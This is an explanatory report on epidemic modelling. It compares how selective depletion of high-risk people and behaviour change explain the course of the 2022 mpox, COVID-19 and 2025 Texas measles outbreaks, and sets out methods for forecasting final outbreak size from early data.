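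Studies of other countries also support behaviour change as an explanation. *The decline of the 2022 Italian mpox epidemic* (Guzzetta et al., 2024) estimated that sexual transmission fell by 61% to 87% in the affected communities. Maniscalco and colleagues cite two models of the British outbreak. One attributed the decline to a 45% fall in the rate at which men had new partners. The other attributed it to a 40% fall in transmission, with immunity also playing an important role. *Monkeypox Virus* describes a survey of about 17,000 men in 13 countries. Half said they had changed their sexual behaviour, and 93% of those had reduced their number of partners.

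Lin, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of global mpox epidemics, 1970–2025*, reviewed direct tests of the depletion hypothesis. Besides the Dutch study, these included an American model that fitted the data worse without behaviour change and vaccination, and a British model that forecast cases less well without behaviour change. These results rule out only the claim that depletion alone ended the outbreak. The review concluded that public health measures and behaviour change mattered, but that depletion also contributed.

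Gubela and colleagues cite De Vos and colleagues' *Potential determinants of the decline in mpox cases in Belgium* (2024), which found that men who caught mpox late in the outbreak had taken fewer sexual risks than earlier patients. This could be because the most sexually active men had already been infected, or because men had generally become more cautious.

### Why the models give such different answers

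Without behaviour change, the models' predictions range from well under 1% of men infected to about a fifth.

| Model | Place | Men infected without behaviour change |
|---|---|---|
| Murayama and colleagues | Countries and US states | 0.15% to 0.74% by the peak, usually more than double that by the end |
| Maniscalco and colleagues | Paris region | About 13% by 31 August |
| Gubela and colleagues | Berlin | 20% |
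| Crenshaw and Onnela | United States | 16% |

The Paris figure uses the model's assumption that doctors detected 60% of infections. The last row comes from *Modeling the 2022 mpox outbreak with a mechanistic network model* (Crenshaw and Onnela, 2025), which also left out vaccination.

Much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about how many men have very large numbers of partners. In Murayama and colleagues' heavy-tailed model, a tiny group accounts for most early transmission, so the outbreak stops growing once enough of that group is immune. Gubela and colleagues instead fitted exponential distributions, in which extremely high numbers of partners are much rarer. Their simulated men averaged about three partners in three months, counting only anal sex without a condom. An R0 of about 2 then required a 65% to 70% chance of infection per partner, compared with 10% in the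 heavy-tailed model. Because more men contributed to transmission, many more had to become immune before the outbreak declined.

Paris also seems to have had a large group of men with many sexual partners. Of the 1,089 Paris residents in the survey used for the model, 44% reported more than ten partners in the previous month and 8% reported more than 50. Infecting less than 1% of the population would leave most of this group susceptible.

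Doctors diagnosed mpox in more than 2% of Berlin's men who have sex with men. That is above all three of Murayama and colleagues' thresholds, even without counting undetected infections. Gubela and colleagues suggest that a threshold below 1% nationally could correspond to a much higher percentage in a city where the most sexually active men are concentrated.

The period over which researchers count partners also matters. In a two-week count, a man who has just been to a festival looks extremely active, although he may have few partners for the rest of the year. Counting over a year smooths out such bursts, but it can also conceal how many partners a man has while he is infectious. Murayama and colleagues spread the annual numbers evenly and assumed that each man's activity stayed the same throughout the outbreak. Depletion is weaker if different men are highly active in May and in July.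 The Paris model also kept the most active men the same from month to month, so this assumption cannot explain why it found less depletion.

Steady relationships have a similar effect. Spicknall, Pollock and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling the Impact of Sexual Networks in the Transmission of Monkeypox virus*, estimated that one-time partnerships made up less than 3% of partnerships on a given day but caused about half of transmission. The rest was between men who had sex with each other more than once. A man can infect a steady partner without having many partners himself, so transmission depends less on the most active men than it would if every encounter were with someone new. This may help explain why Hvid and colleagues found so little effect of immunity, but it can't explain the Paris result, because that model treated every contact as a separate one-day partnership.

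The models also differ in the share of infections that doctors diagnosed. Gubela and colleagues estimated 22% to 28% in Berlin, while Maniscalco and colleagues assumed 60% in Paris. At 60%, the reported cases in Paris correspond to about 2,600 infections, or 4% of the men. At 25%, the total is about 6,100, or 9%, so depletion could have contributed more. However, the Paris model fitted considerably worse when Maniscalco and colleagues lowered the diagnosed share to 20%, even with behaviour change included.

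Gubela and colleagues say that an antibody survey of men in Berlin supports the lower detection rate. It also found, as their model predicts, that men with more partners were more likely to have been infected. But the three most active categories contained only 12 men, so the survey provides little information about the group in dispute. Researchers recruited participants at sexual health clinics and testing centres, which probably attract more active men than average. Some older men may also have had antibodies from childhood smallpox vaccination, because the smallpox and mpox viruses are closely related.

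### After behaviour returned to normal

If caution alone had ended the outbreak, the outbreak should have returned once men stopped being cautious. Their caution did fade. *The impact of the COVID-19 and mpox outbreaks on behaviours* estimated that, among 146 men in a clinical trial, the share whose behaviour mpox had affected fell from 41.9% in November 2022 to 6.0% in September 2024. Fred Hutch's *Viral sparks sustain mpox transmission in Los Angeles* (2026) describes simulations suggesting that sexual behaviour in Los Angeles had largely returned to normal by 2023 and 2024. The virus kept arriving in the city, but most introductions led to little or no further spread.

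Immunity must therefore have been limiting the spread by then, but it could have come from infection or vaccines. When Gubela and colleagues reintroduced the virus into their simulated Berlin, the new outbreak infected an average of 0.06% of men if only past infections gave immunity, and 3.71% if only vaccines did. Infection was more effective because it had reached the most active men, while vaccination was spread more evenly. In a Dutch model that Lin and colleagues reviewed, by contrast, immunity from infection alone reduced a future outbreak by only 16.6%, compared with 74% when vaccination was included. Hvid and colleagues also attribute most of the continuing protection in Europe to vaccines. The absence of another large wave therefore doesn't show how much depletion contributed in 2022.

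### A forecast made in June 2022

A forecaster who applied the homogeneous model in June 2022 would have predicted a very large outbreak. Lin and colleagues' pooled estimate of the reproduction number in 2022–23 is 2.66, which corresponds to a final size of 91%, or about 59,000 men in the Paris region. For Berlin, Gubela and colleagues' R0 of 2.13 gives a final size of 83%.

| City | Homogeneous forecast | Model without behaviour change | Estimate for the real outbreak |
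|---|---|---|---|
| Berlin | 83% | 20% | 12% |
| Paris region | 91% | About 13% by 31 August | About 4% by 31 August |

Most of the error in the homogeneous forecast therefore seems to come from ignoring differences between men, even in the Paris study, which attributes the end of the outbreak mainly to behaviour change. The comparison is rough, because the Berlin model without behaviour change fitted the data less well and the simulated Paris outbreak might have continued after August. Smallpox vaccination, which about 47% of the simulated men in Paris had received, also reduced the spread there. But if these models are even approximately right, the dispute over depletion and behaviour is mainly about the gap between the last two columns.

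If depletion was the main cause of the decline, a forecaster could have predicted an early peak without knowing how men would react to the outbreak, because surveys of sexual partners already existed. But the prediction would have depended heavily on which survey they used. Murayama and colleagues' thresholds imply that the Paris outbreak would have peaked after about 100 to 480 infections, with a final total usually more than double that number. Doctors in the region had reported 1,530 cases by the end of August, and the true number of infections was higher.

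If behaviour change was the main cause, the forecaster would have needed separate forecasts for the different ways people might respond to the outbreak. In Maniscalco and colleagues' model, the Paris peak came about a month later without behaviour change or further vaccination of contacts, with roughly 3.5 times as many new cases. They estimated that behaviour change prevented 68% of cases, but the 95% range ran from 15% to 99%. A forecaster in June would have had even less evidence, because the largest changes in behaviour were only beginning.

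Early case counts could not have distinguished depletion from caution, for the same reasons as in Germany's first COVID-19 wave. Weekly surveys of partner numbers, particularly among the most active men, would have shown whether contacts were falling. Repeated antibody tests in the same group would have shown how many men were already immune. The distinction mattered for advice as well as for the forecast, because a decline caused by depletion could have continued after men resumed their usual behaviour, while one caused mainly by caution could have reversed unless vaccines reached the most active men first.

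## Why did early claims of herd immunity to COVID-19 fail?

In 2020 several research teams calculated that COVID-19 epidemics could stop growing after infecting 10% to 20% of the population, instead of the 60% to 70% that the homogeneous model implied. Later waves showed that these thresholds were too low. People do differ in their risk of infection, but the lowest estimates assumed larger and more lasting differences than the evidence supports. Assuming too much lasting variation makes the forecast too small, the opposite of the homogeneous model's error.

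### Thresholds of 10% to 20%

In May 2020, Gomes, Corder and colleagues applied the gamma model to COVID-19 in *Individual variation in susceptibility or exposure to SARS-CoV-2*. With an R0 between 2.5 and 3 and a CV between 2 and 4, they estimated a herd immunity threshold of 10% to 20%. Nobody had measured the CV for COVID-19, so they took values from earlier studies, mostly of other diseases.

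| Disease | What varied | CV |
|---|---|---|
| Malaria (Amazon and Africa) | Susceptibility or exposure | 1.8 and 2.1 |
| Tuberculosis (Portugal and Brazil) | Susceptibility or exposure | 2.4 and 3.3 |
| SARS (Singapore and Beijing) | Infectivity | 2.6 and 2.6 |
| COVID-19 | Infectivity | 3.2 |

None of these figures measures how much people differed in their risk of catching COVID-19. Mosquitoes spread malaria, so exposure depends heavily on where people live. The COVID-19 figure describes how much infectivity varies, which changes the threshold only if infectivity is related to susceptibility. Gomes and colleagues knew this, but argued that superspreaders may infect many people because they have many contacts, which would also make them more likely to be infected. They added that nobody yet knew for certain how much people vary.

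The model's projections depended heavily on the chosen coefficient of variation (CV). Fitted to Italy's first wave with a CV of 3, the model suggested that the epidemic was mostly over. With a CV of 1, it projected a large second wave, which did occur that autumn.

The team then tried to infer the CV from the epidemics themselves. Measuring everyone's susceptibility would not have been feasible, according to Agência FAPESP, a Brazilian research funder's news service. In November 2020, Aguas, Corder and colleagues fitted the model to daily cases, allowing for social distancing, in *Herd immunity thresholds for SARS-CoV-2 estimated from unfolding epidemics*. They estimated a CV of 3.9 and a threshold of 10% to 11% for Belgium, and a CV of about 1.5 and a threshold of 25% to 27% for England.

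These values would make the variance in susceptibility almost seven times as large in Belgium as in England. Such a large difference between neighbouring countries is hard to explain. More likely, the fit attributed some of the effect of caution or restrictions to variation in susceptibility, as the fits to Germany's first wave did.

The paper's summary nevertheless gave thresholds of around 10% to 20% and included the statement that "some populations may be close to achieving herd immunity". Other models gave similar figures. Neipel and colleagues, for example, calculated a threshold of about 8% for an R0 of 2.5 and a k of 0.1. *COVID-19: Rethinking the Lockdown Groupthink* (2021) cited the low thresholds to argue against lockdowns. By August 2021 Aguas and colleagues had rewritten their paper to cover Spain and Portugal, and its summary no longer included the 10% to 20% range or the statement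 about populations close to herd immunity.

### A smaller effect from age and activity

Britton, Ball and Trapman (2020), in *A mathematical model reveals the influence of population heterogeneity on herd immunity*, reached a more moderate result. They divided people by age and into three levels of social activity. With an R0 of 2.5, they found a herd immunity threshold of 43%, compared with 60% in the homogeneous model.

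This approach includes only the differences that the modeller lists. Two people of the same age and activity level have the same risk in the model, even if one works in a hospital and the other at home. Gomes and colleagues pointed out that averaging contacts within age groups hides most of the variation between individuals. They calculated CVs of only 0.3 to 0.5 from a standard set of age-group contact data. The 43% threshold could therefore have been too high. But the age and activity model did not infer variation in risk from an epidemic curve, so the modellers were less likely to mistake a change in behaviour for such variation.

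Britton and colleagues also warned that very strict measures would prevent herd immunity from developing, so infections would surge again if governments lifted the measures too quickly.

### The immunity factor in New York and Chicago

Alexei Tkachenko, Sergei Maslov and colleagues tried to measure how quickly immunity was reducing transmission. Their paper, *Time-dependent heterogeneity leads to transient suppression of the COVID-19 epidemic*, uses the approximation introduced earlier, in which s is the uninfected fraction:

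Re ≈ R0 × (1 − λ(1 − s))

If the immunity factor λ is 4, infecting 1% of the population lowers Re by about 4%, compared with 1% in the homogeneous model.

The formula for λ follows from the effect of infection pressure on people with different traits. Let x be a person's susceptibility and c their infectivity. After a cumulative infection pressure A, Re is proportional to the average of cx exp(−xA). Early in an outbreak, exp(−xA) is close to 1 − xA, and A is close to the fraction infected. Re therefore falls in proportion to the fraction infected, multiplied by

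λ = (average of cx²) / (average of cx)

For gamma distributions, λ is the exponent in the earlier formulas for Re. It equals 1 + CV² if only susceptibility varies and 1 + 2CV² if contact activity varies. Studies of face-to-face contact suggest that activity roughly follows an exponential distribution, which has a CV of 1. λ would then be 3 if each person's activity never changed.

Because Re = R0 × s^λ in those formulas, a graph of log Re against log s is a straight line with slope λ. Tkachenko and colleagues used hospital admissions, intensive-care occupancy and deaths to reconstruct Re and s over time in New York City and Chicago. They measured the slope in the weeks after stay-at-home orders began but before officials relaxed them, when the researchers expected contacts to be fairly steady.

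The slope was about 4.5 in New York and similar in Chicago, but the Chicago estimate covered a narrower range of s because the first wave there infected a smaller share of people. After correcting for changes in movement recorded by Google, the researchers estimated that λ was 4.1 in New York.

Even the corrected figure could be too high, because movement data don't record whether people wear masks or keep their distance. If the true λ was 2 and the uninfected share of the city fell from 90% to 80%, immunity would have lowered Re by 21%. If people's caution also reduced transmission by 25% over the same weeks, Re would have fallen by about 41% in total, the same fall that immunity alone would produce with a λ of 4.5.

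Tkachenko and colleagues estimated a λ of 5.3 by comparing the fall in each US state's reproduction number by 17 May 2020 with the share of its people still uninfected. They found Re would have been about 54% of R0 in a state with no infections, which roughly indicates the effect of restrictions and caution. But people in badly hit states may have been more cautious than people elsewhere, in which case some of the fall attributed to immunity would be due to their extra caution.

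### When different people become active

Selective depletion slows an outbreak permanently only if differences in risk last, but how much contact each person has with others changes over time. A student may go to several parties a week one month and stay home to study the next.

Short bursts of social activity matter because people who catch COVID-19 tend to pass it on about five days later, so someone infected during a burst may still be socialising a lot when they become infectious. A fast outbreak therefore infects many of the people who happen to be active during those weeks, and their immunity slows the outbreak sharply. A few months later, other people are active, and many of them have never had the virus.

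In the two-group city described earlier, where contact activity varies and R0 is 2, the outbreak infects 80% of the active group and 12% of the city, and leaves Re at about 0.4. If the active people then become less active and a random tenth of the city becomes active instead, only 12% of the new active group is immune, so Re rises to about 1.8. If the virus returns, a second wave infects another 9% of the city, although nobody has lost their immunity and the virus has not changed. Replacing just half of the active group would raise Re to about 1.2, still enough for a new wave.

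Tkachenko and colleagues call the temporary protection "transient collective immunity". In their theory, λ is high during a fast first wave because both lasting differences between people and short bursts of activity contribute to it. As activity patterns change, the contribution from the bursts fades and λ falls to a long-term value of about 2. With an R0 of 3, a drop in λ from 4 to 2 raises the threshold from 24% to 42%. If a wave stopped growing in a city after infecting 24% of people, Re would later rise from 1 to about 1.7, even though the same people were still immune.

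The long-term λ of 2 is less certain than the theory behind it. Tkachenko and colleagues based it on the exponential distribution of contacts and an assumption that short bursts account for most of the variation in activity at any one time, rather than estimating it from later waves. If lasting differences mattered more, the long-term λ would be closer to 3. The researchers also note that little is known about how quickly people's activity changes, so they could not predict precisely when the protection would fade.

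Lockdowns could have a similar effect. *Key questions for modelling COVID-19 exit strategies* (2020) points out that restrictions changed who met whom, and therefore who became immune. During a lockdown, a nurse or warehouse worker is much more likely to catch the virus than someone who normally spends every weekend in nightclubs. When the clubs reopen, the clubgoer may have many contacts again and still be susceptible.

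### Later estimates for England and Scotland

The final version of the May 2020 paper (Gomes, Ferreira et al., 2022) gave higher thresholds. The researchers fitted models to daily deaths in England and Scotland up to 1 February 2021, covering two waves, and assumed that 0.9% of infections were fatal. The estimated CV was 1.5 if people differed only in susceptibility and 1.1 if they differed only in contact activity. Both models put the threshold at 25% to 29%, compared with 63% to 66% in the homogeneous model.

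The models in which people's risk varied fitted the deaths much better than the homogeneous model. But each model also used a curve with few adjustable parts to estimate how restrictions, caution, the seasons and new variants changed transmission. The homogeneous model could therefore have fitted poorly because people differ in risk, because transmission changed in a more complicated way than the curve allowed, or for both reasons. Gomes and colleagues caution that their margins of error may be too narrow.

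Estimates of the herd immunity threshold based on deaths up to 1 July 2020 were much less certain. If transmission stayed constant after the first lockdown began, the estimated threshold was about 34%, with a 95% range from 25% to 57%. If transmission instead rose towards normal over 120 days after the lockdown, the estimate was about 15%. The estimate from the same wave therefore depended on how quickly people were assumed to resume their usual contacts.

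Gomes and colleagues dispute that short-lived variation made much difference. They argue that it would have caused the estimated CV to fall when they added data from the second wave, but the estimates from one wave and two waves were consistent. This is weak evidence, because the first-wave CV for susceptibility was 1.4 or 2.5, depending on the assumption about contacts. The two-wave estimate was 1.5, which is slightly higher than 1.4 but much lower than 2.5.

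They also compared their estimates with contact surveys from several countries, in which people recorded whom they met. The CVs in these surveys ranged from 0.7 to 1.5 and averaged 0.9. These results support a CV near 1 and suggest that values of 3 or 4 are much too high, at least for contacts. But most surveys covered a single day, so some of the differences they recorded may have been temporary. In a two-day Belgian survey, the CV was about 1.4 on one day and 1.6 on the other, but only 1.1 when the researchers averaged each person's contacts over both days. Averages over several months would probably vary even less between people.

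Converting the estimates to the immunity factor makes them easier to compare. The thresholds in this table all assume an R0 of 3, so some differ slightly from the published figures.

| Estimate | λ | Herd immunity threshold |
|---|---|---|
| No variation | 1 | 67% |
| Britton and colleagues, age and activity | 1.6 | 49% |
| Tkachenko and colleagues, long term | 2 | 42% |
| Gomes and colleagues, 2022 | 3.2 to 3.5 | 27% to 29% |
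| Tkachenko and colleagues, New York's first wave | 4.1 to 4.5 | 22% to 24% |
| Gomes and colleagues, 2020, susceptibility with a CV of 2 to 4 | 5 to 17 | 6% to 20% |

### What happened in New York and Manaus

Using data up to the end of May 2020, Tkachenko and colleagues projected that ending every restriction would cause almost no second wave in New York that summer and a reduced one in Chicago. At first they concluded that New York had probably reached herd immunity. By January 2021 they had changed this to transient immunity and said the city could still have further waves.

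Antibody surveys in the spring of 2020 suggested that about a fifth of New Yorkers had caught the virus, close to the herd immunity threshold implied by a λ of 4.5. There were few cases that summer, but many restrictions remained, so the projection for a full reopening was never tested. Another large wave began in the autumn, before faster-spreading variants were common in the city, which showed that the spring infections had not given New York lasting herd immunity.

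About 66% of people in Manaus, Brazil, caught the virus in the first wave, when control measures were light. This puts a rough upper limit on lasting variation in susceptibility. With the early reproduction number of 2.3, gamma-distributed susceptibility with a CV of 2 would have given a final size of only 27%. A final size of 66% requires a CV of about 0.8, or less if caution also helped to limit the wave. The 66% estimate includes a large correction for fading antibodies, but that correction would have to be badly wrong to make a CV of 2 plausible. Manaus had another deadly wave in early 2021, when a new variant was spreading.

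### Four reasons for a later wave

A second wave could occur even if the estimated threshold was correct, for example because restrictions ended, the virus changed, immunity faded, or different people became socially active.

Ending restrictions can restart an epidemic even when immunity lasts. Suppose R0 is 3, people differ in susceptibility with a CV of 1.5, and restrictions halve transmission. Infections start to decline once about 12% of people have had the virus, but the herd immunity threshold without restrictions is 29%, so the epidemic can grow again if restrictions end soon after the peak. Cold weather can also restart an epidemic by increasing transmission, and Gomes and colleagues think it probably started Britain's second wave in autumn 2020.

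New variants made the later waves larger. Gomes and colleagues assumed that alpha was 30% more transmissible than the original virus, and delta 40% more transmissible than alpha. These assumptions raised their estimate of England's herd immunity threshold from 25–27% to 30–33% for alpha and 36–40% for delta. But Britain's second wave was already under way when alpha emerged, so alpha cannot have started it.

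Fading immunity is also an unlikely cause of the waves in late 2020. Montalbán, Corder and Gomes (2020), in *Herd immunity under individual variation and reinfection*, showed that an infection can persist indefinitely in a population if previously infected people have more than 1/R0 times the risk of infection of people never infected. With an R0 of 3, that limit is one-third. Gomes and colleagues cite a study of English health workers and use a relative risk of about one-tenth. Adding reinfection at that level hardly changed their estimated thresholds. Lost immunity became a greater problem as time passed and the virus evolved. With delta's R0 of about 5, the limit falls to one-fifth.

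Changes in contact activity are the hardest cause to check because case counts don't show them. Two cities with the same number of immune people and the same total number of contacts could have different reproduction numbers because different people were making the contacts. New York's autumn wave is consistent with such a change, but cold weather and looser restrictions could also explain it.

### Can a moving threshold explain the failed forecasts?

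Gomes and colleagues stress that their threshold of 25% to 29% applies to the virus of early 2020 and rises when transmission increases. This is a fair defence of their later estimates. They calculate that about 25% of people in England had been infected by November 2021, which would put England only just at the threshold for the original virus and well below the one for delta. The winter wave of 2020–21 and further infections in 2021 are therefore consistent with their threshold. However, their estimate of how many people had been infected comes from a model, and it would be higher if fewer than 0.9% of infections were fatal.

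The defence works less well for the thresholds of 10% to 20%. The researchers calculated these from an R0 of 2.5 to 3, which already assumes normal contacts, so a return to normal contacts would not raise them. New variants would not have raised them much either if people differed as widely as the models assumed. With a CV of 3 in susceptibility, increasing R0 from 3 to 5 raises the threshold only from 10% to 15%.

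Deaths in England provide another check on the largest values. Gomes and colleagues estimated how many people would have died there without behaviour changes, lockdowns or vaccines. The first two rows of the table show their estimates, and the other two show results from the gamma formula with the same fatality rate and an R0 of 2.7.

| CV of susceptibility | Share of people infected | Deaths in England |
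|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91% | 460,000 |
| 1.5 | 45% | 225,000 |
| 2 | 31% | 154,000 |
| 3 | 16% | 82,000 |

England had recorded more than 90,000 deaths by the start of February 2021, despite three lockdowns, and Gomes and colleagues count another 26,129 by 1 November. Even if the virus had been as transmissible as alpha from the beginning, a CV of 3 would give only about 100,000 deaths without lockdowns. So unless the fatality rate was much higher than 0.9%, a lasting CV of 3 is too large. The death toll alone does not rule out a CV of 2, although the result from Manaus makes it unlikely.

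All of this is consistent with selective depletion as a mechanism. With an R0 of 3, a λ of 2 would still lower the threshold from 67% to 42%. Later waves would still be smaller than the homogeneous model predicts, even after the active group had refilled. Even the result from Manaus is consistent with moderate variation in risk.

The size of the effect during the COVID-19 pandemic is still unknown. Carlsson, Wittsten and Söderberg-Nauclér (2023), in *A note on variable susceptibility, the herd-immunity threshold and modeling*, accept that variation in susceptibility reduces the peak and final size of an epidemic, but describe the effect as almost impossible to measure. They show that a model can represent it by treating a fraction of the population as immune from the start. An epidemic curve may help estimate this fraction, but it cannot show whether the same people will still be at low risk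 in the next wave. To find out, researchers would have to track the same people's contacts and infections for months.

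## What can a forecaster say from early data?

Recent growth is a reasonable guide to the next few weeks of an outbreak but a poor guide to its final size, so a forecaster should treat the two separately. The table shows both forecasts for a city of one million people with 1,000 infections so far. The total is doubling every 7 days, and R0 is 2.

| Assumption | Total after 4 weeks | Total after 6 weeks | Final total |
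|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential growth continues | 16,000 | 64,000 | No limit |
| Everyone is equally susceptible | 15,600 | 58,500 | 800,000 |
| Gamma susceptibility, k = 0.25 | 14,400 | 44,300 | 230,000 |

At four weeks the highest forecast is only 11% above the lowest, so the forecaster hardly needs to know how much people differ in susceptibility. At six weeks the difference is 44%, and the two possible final totals differ by a factor of 3.5. The forecasts diverge sooner if more people have already been infected when the forecast is made.

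### A range for the 7-day example

A forecast of final size can be built in four steps:

1. Convert the growth rate into several values of R0, using the shortest and longest plausible generation intervals.
2. Choose several amounts of variation in susceptibility, and give each a weight according to how plausible it is.
3. Calculate the final size for every combination.
4. Report the spread of results, and say what they assume about behaviour.

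With the SIR formula, a 7-day doubling time gives an R0 of 1.5 if the mean infectious period is 5 days, 2 if it is 10 days and 2.5 if it is 15 days. Early in an outbreak of a new disease, all three infectious periods might be plausible.

The weights in the second step are a prior, which describes what the forecaster believes before seeing the data. For a new respiratory virus, the forecaster can reasonably centre them on a CV of about 1. Gomes and colleagues estimated CVs of 1.1 to 1.5 for COVID-19 in Britain, and the contact surveys they compared had an average CV of 0.9. The first wave in Manaus points to 0.8 or less. A sexually transmitted infection would need much more weight on high values.

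| CV of susceptibility | Weight | Final size, R0 = 1.5 | Final size, R0 = 2 | Final size, R0 = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 58% | 80% | 89% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 49% | 70% | 80% |
| 1 | 35% | 33% | 50% | 60% |
| 1.5 | 20% | 22% | 34% | 41% |
| 2 (k = 0.25) | 10% | 14% | 23% | 29% |

If an R0 of 2 gets half the weight and the other two values get a quarter each, the average final size is 50%, or about 500,000 infections in the city. About 90% of the weight lies between 23% and 80%, or between 230,000 and 800,000 infections. This forecast assumes that nobody changes their behaviour and the authorities do nothing.

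Measuring R0 more precisely would not narrow this range. Even if the forecaster knew that R0 was exactly 2, the possible final sizes would still run from 23% to 80%. Knowing instead that the CV was exactly 1 would narrow them to between 33% and 60%.

Early case counts barely change the weights, so they do little to correct a poor choice of prior, although its effect normally shrinks as data come in. Another forecaster might give the five rows weights of 5%, 10%, 25%, 30% and 30%, which would lower the average final size to 39%. Publishing the results under both sets of weights is better than choosing one.

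The margin of error around a single best-fit curve covers chance variation in the counts but not uncertainty about the model's assumptions. After allowing for the uncertainty in R0, an analyst who assumes equal susceptibility gets a final size of 58% to 89%, while one who assumes a k of 0.25 gets 14% to 29%. These ranges don't overlap, although both models fit the same early data equally well. Under the weights in the table, there is a more than 60% chance that the final size falls below 58%, the bottom of the first range.

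The table somewhat understates the true uncertainty because it assumes that susceptibility follows a gamma distribution and that people differ in no other way. Changing either assumption moved the final size by about 12 percentage points in the earlier lognormal and contact-activity examples.

### Four tools

The power-law SIR model is the easiest way to produce such a table. It needs the growth rate, the generation interval, the population size and a value of k, and it differs from the ordinary SIR model only in the power to which s is raised. Its results are misleading when an analyst estimates k from a curve that has begun to bend, as happened with the fits to Germany's first COVID-19 wave. Analysts can avoid this problem by running the model with several fixed values of k.

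Carlsson and colleagues simplify further by treating part of the population as completely immune and the rest as equally susceptible. When susceptibility has a mean of 1, their formula for the fraction who are not immune becomes

ω = 1/(1 + CV²)

The herd immunity threshold and the final size are then both equal to their values in the homogeneous model multiplied by ω. An analyst can add this adjustment to almost any existing model by changing the number of people who start out immune.

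They prove that the substitute stays close to the full model, but how close depends on the distribution. In their example, with three levels of susceptibility in the ratio 100:10:2 and an R0 of 1.66, about 32% of people are infected in the full model and 29% in the substitute. The substitute works best when one group accounts for nearly all transmission. If susceptibility follows a gamma distribution, the substitute always underestimates the outbreak's size (16% instead of 23% with an R0 of 2 and a CV of 2), so its forecast is better read as a low estimate than as a central one.

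The immune fraction exists only in the model. Carlsson and colleagues found that differences in age and social activity produce the same curves as differences in susceptibility, so an estimate of the fraction does not show what causes it or whether it will last. They also report that after the first wave in 2020, about 11% of people in the Stockholm region had had COVID-19, and by February 2021 about 22% had. A forecaster who assumed the outbreak had ended with the first wave and estimated the immune fraction from it would have failed to predict the second wave.

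Frailty growth models need even less information. Yan and Chowell (2024), in *Modeling sub-exponential epidemic growth dynamics through unobserved individual heterogeneity*, assume that infected people differ in how quickly they produce new cases. If this frailty follows a gamma distribution with variance v, and the outbreak starts with one case, the cumulative number of cases after time t is

C(t) = (1 + v r t)^(1/v)

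Growth is exponential when v is close to 0 and linear when v is 1. With a starting doubling time of 7 days and a v of 0.2, one case becomes 9 after four weeks and 77 after ten weeks, compared with 16 and 1,024 under exponential growth.

The model is useful for forecasts a few weeks ahead, and reviews of the Ebola forecasts found that models which restrained growth did better. But it contains no population size, so its curve rises forever and cannot give a final size. With a v of 0.2, the growth rate halves once cases have multiplied 32-fold, whether the outbreak is in a village or a country of 100 million, so the slowdown does not come from selective depletion of the most susceptible people.

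Yan and Chowell point out that different combinations of a changing underlying growth rate and a frailty distribution can produce the same curve. They therefore hold the underlying rate constant and choose the distribution in advance, so any change in behaviour will show up as frailty. The choice of distribution matters more as the forecast gets longer. Replacing the gamma with an inverse Gaussian of the same variance raises the total by 6% after four weeks and by 44% after ten.

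Final-size software is a better choice when a forecaster has information about specific groups. Epiverse-TRACE's free R package finalsize solves the final-size equation for a population divided by age and risk. It needs R0, the size of each age group, the susceptibility of each risk group and the share of people in it. Data on contacts between age groups are optional.

Users can easily enter the wrong R0 in finalsize. The package takes the value for a population in which everyone has a susceptibility of 1, and users then enter lower susceptibilities for less susceptible groups. In the example in *Modelling heterogeneous susceptibility*, susceptibilities of 0.75 to 1 reduce an R0 of 1.5 to an effective value of 1.26. An R0 calculated from observed growth already reflects people's actual susceptibility, so entering it directly counts the reduction twice. In the two-group city, where the less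 susceptible people have 1/36 of the others' susceptibility, entering an R0 of 2 instead of the correct 16 would produce an effective value of 0.25 and no outbreak. Analysts can catch this mistake by checking that the package's effective value matches the one they observed.

The package also leaves out any variation within the groups the user lists. If the user groups people only by age and vaccination, the forecast will usually be too high for a disease where other lasting differences matter.

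### Data that would narrow the range

Contact surveys are the quickest source of data, because researchers can run them before an outbreak or use existing ones. The most useful surveys follow the same people for several weeks, which helps separate lasting differences between people from temporary ones.

Contact tracers can start collecting data on repeat exposures in the first weeks. Comparing first and second exposures, as described earlier, is one of the few ways to learn about susceptibility before growth slows.

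Case reports contain some information about who is infected early and who is infected later. In the two-group city, the highly susceptible tenth accounts for 80% of new cases at the start. Its share is still 79% when 1% of the city has been infected, then falls to 72% at 5% and 61% when Re reaches 1. The share would hardly change if growth slowed because everyone had become equally cautious, so a fall can help explain a slowdown, though it comes too late for the first forecast. Case reports show this fall only if they record the right characteristic, such as occupation or number of partners, and not only age and sex.

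Antibody surveys take longest to become useful, because few people have antibodies at first. The surveys need to cover high-risk and low-risk groups separately. A citywide figure of 5% could mean that half of a small high-risk group is immune, or that immunity is spread evenly.

### Measles in West Texas

Two recent measles outbreaks in the United States provide a test of how well early growth predicts final size. In 2025, measles spread from a Mennonite community with low vaccination rates in Gaines County, Texas. The Texas Tribune (2025) reported that the outbreak grew from two cases in late January to more than 270 by 21 March.

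In *Modeling and Characterizing the Growth of the Texas–New Mexico Measles Outbreak* (2025), González-Parra, Vestrand and Mujynya estimated a growth rate of 0.66 per week from new cases, a doubling time of about 7.4 days. They assumed that 95% of people in the five worst-affected counties were immune, leaving 6,446 susceptible. Each early case infected about 2.5 others according to their exponential method, about 1.5 according to their SIR model, and about 3.75 according to a model with a delay before people become infectious.

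Putting their estimates into the homogeneous equation gives totals of about 3,800, 5,800 and 6,300 cases, though they did not forecast a final size themselves. *Characteristics of Patients Hospitalized with Measles During an Outbreak* reports that Texas confirmed 762 cases, which is 12% of the assumed number of susceptible people.

The procedure above does better but still predicts too many cases. For the 6,446 people, the range of 23% to 80% gives about 1,500 to 5,200 cases. For variation in susceptibility alone to explain the outcome, the CV would have to be about 2.3 if each early case infected 1.5 others, or 3.5 if it infected 2.5. Unreported cases would explain part of the gap, but there may have been more susceptible people than assumed, which would widen it. *Modeling the Impact of MMR Vaccination Strategies on Measles Outbreaks in Texas* (Bi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) gives a vaccination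 rate of only 82% among kindergarten children in Gaines County, where more than half of the state's cases occurred.

The procedure most likely failed because it does not account for people trying to stop the outbreak. People in Texas did respond, and AJMC's *Early Measles Vaccination Surges in Texas Infants Amid 2025 Outbreak* (2025) describes a sharp rise in early vaccination of infants between February and April. Clustering probably mattered too, because susceptible people who live in separate communities do not all face the same outbreak.

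Adults made up 9.2% of the first 325 cases but 32.4% of the total, so about half of the later patients were adults. Depletion of unvaccinated children would produce this shift, but it would also occur if parents had their children vaccinated or if the virus moved to places where more of the susceptible people were adults. A count of the unvaccinated children in Gaines County who had still not caught measles would help to separate these explanations.

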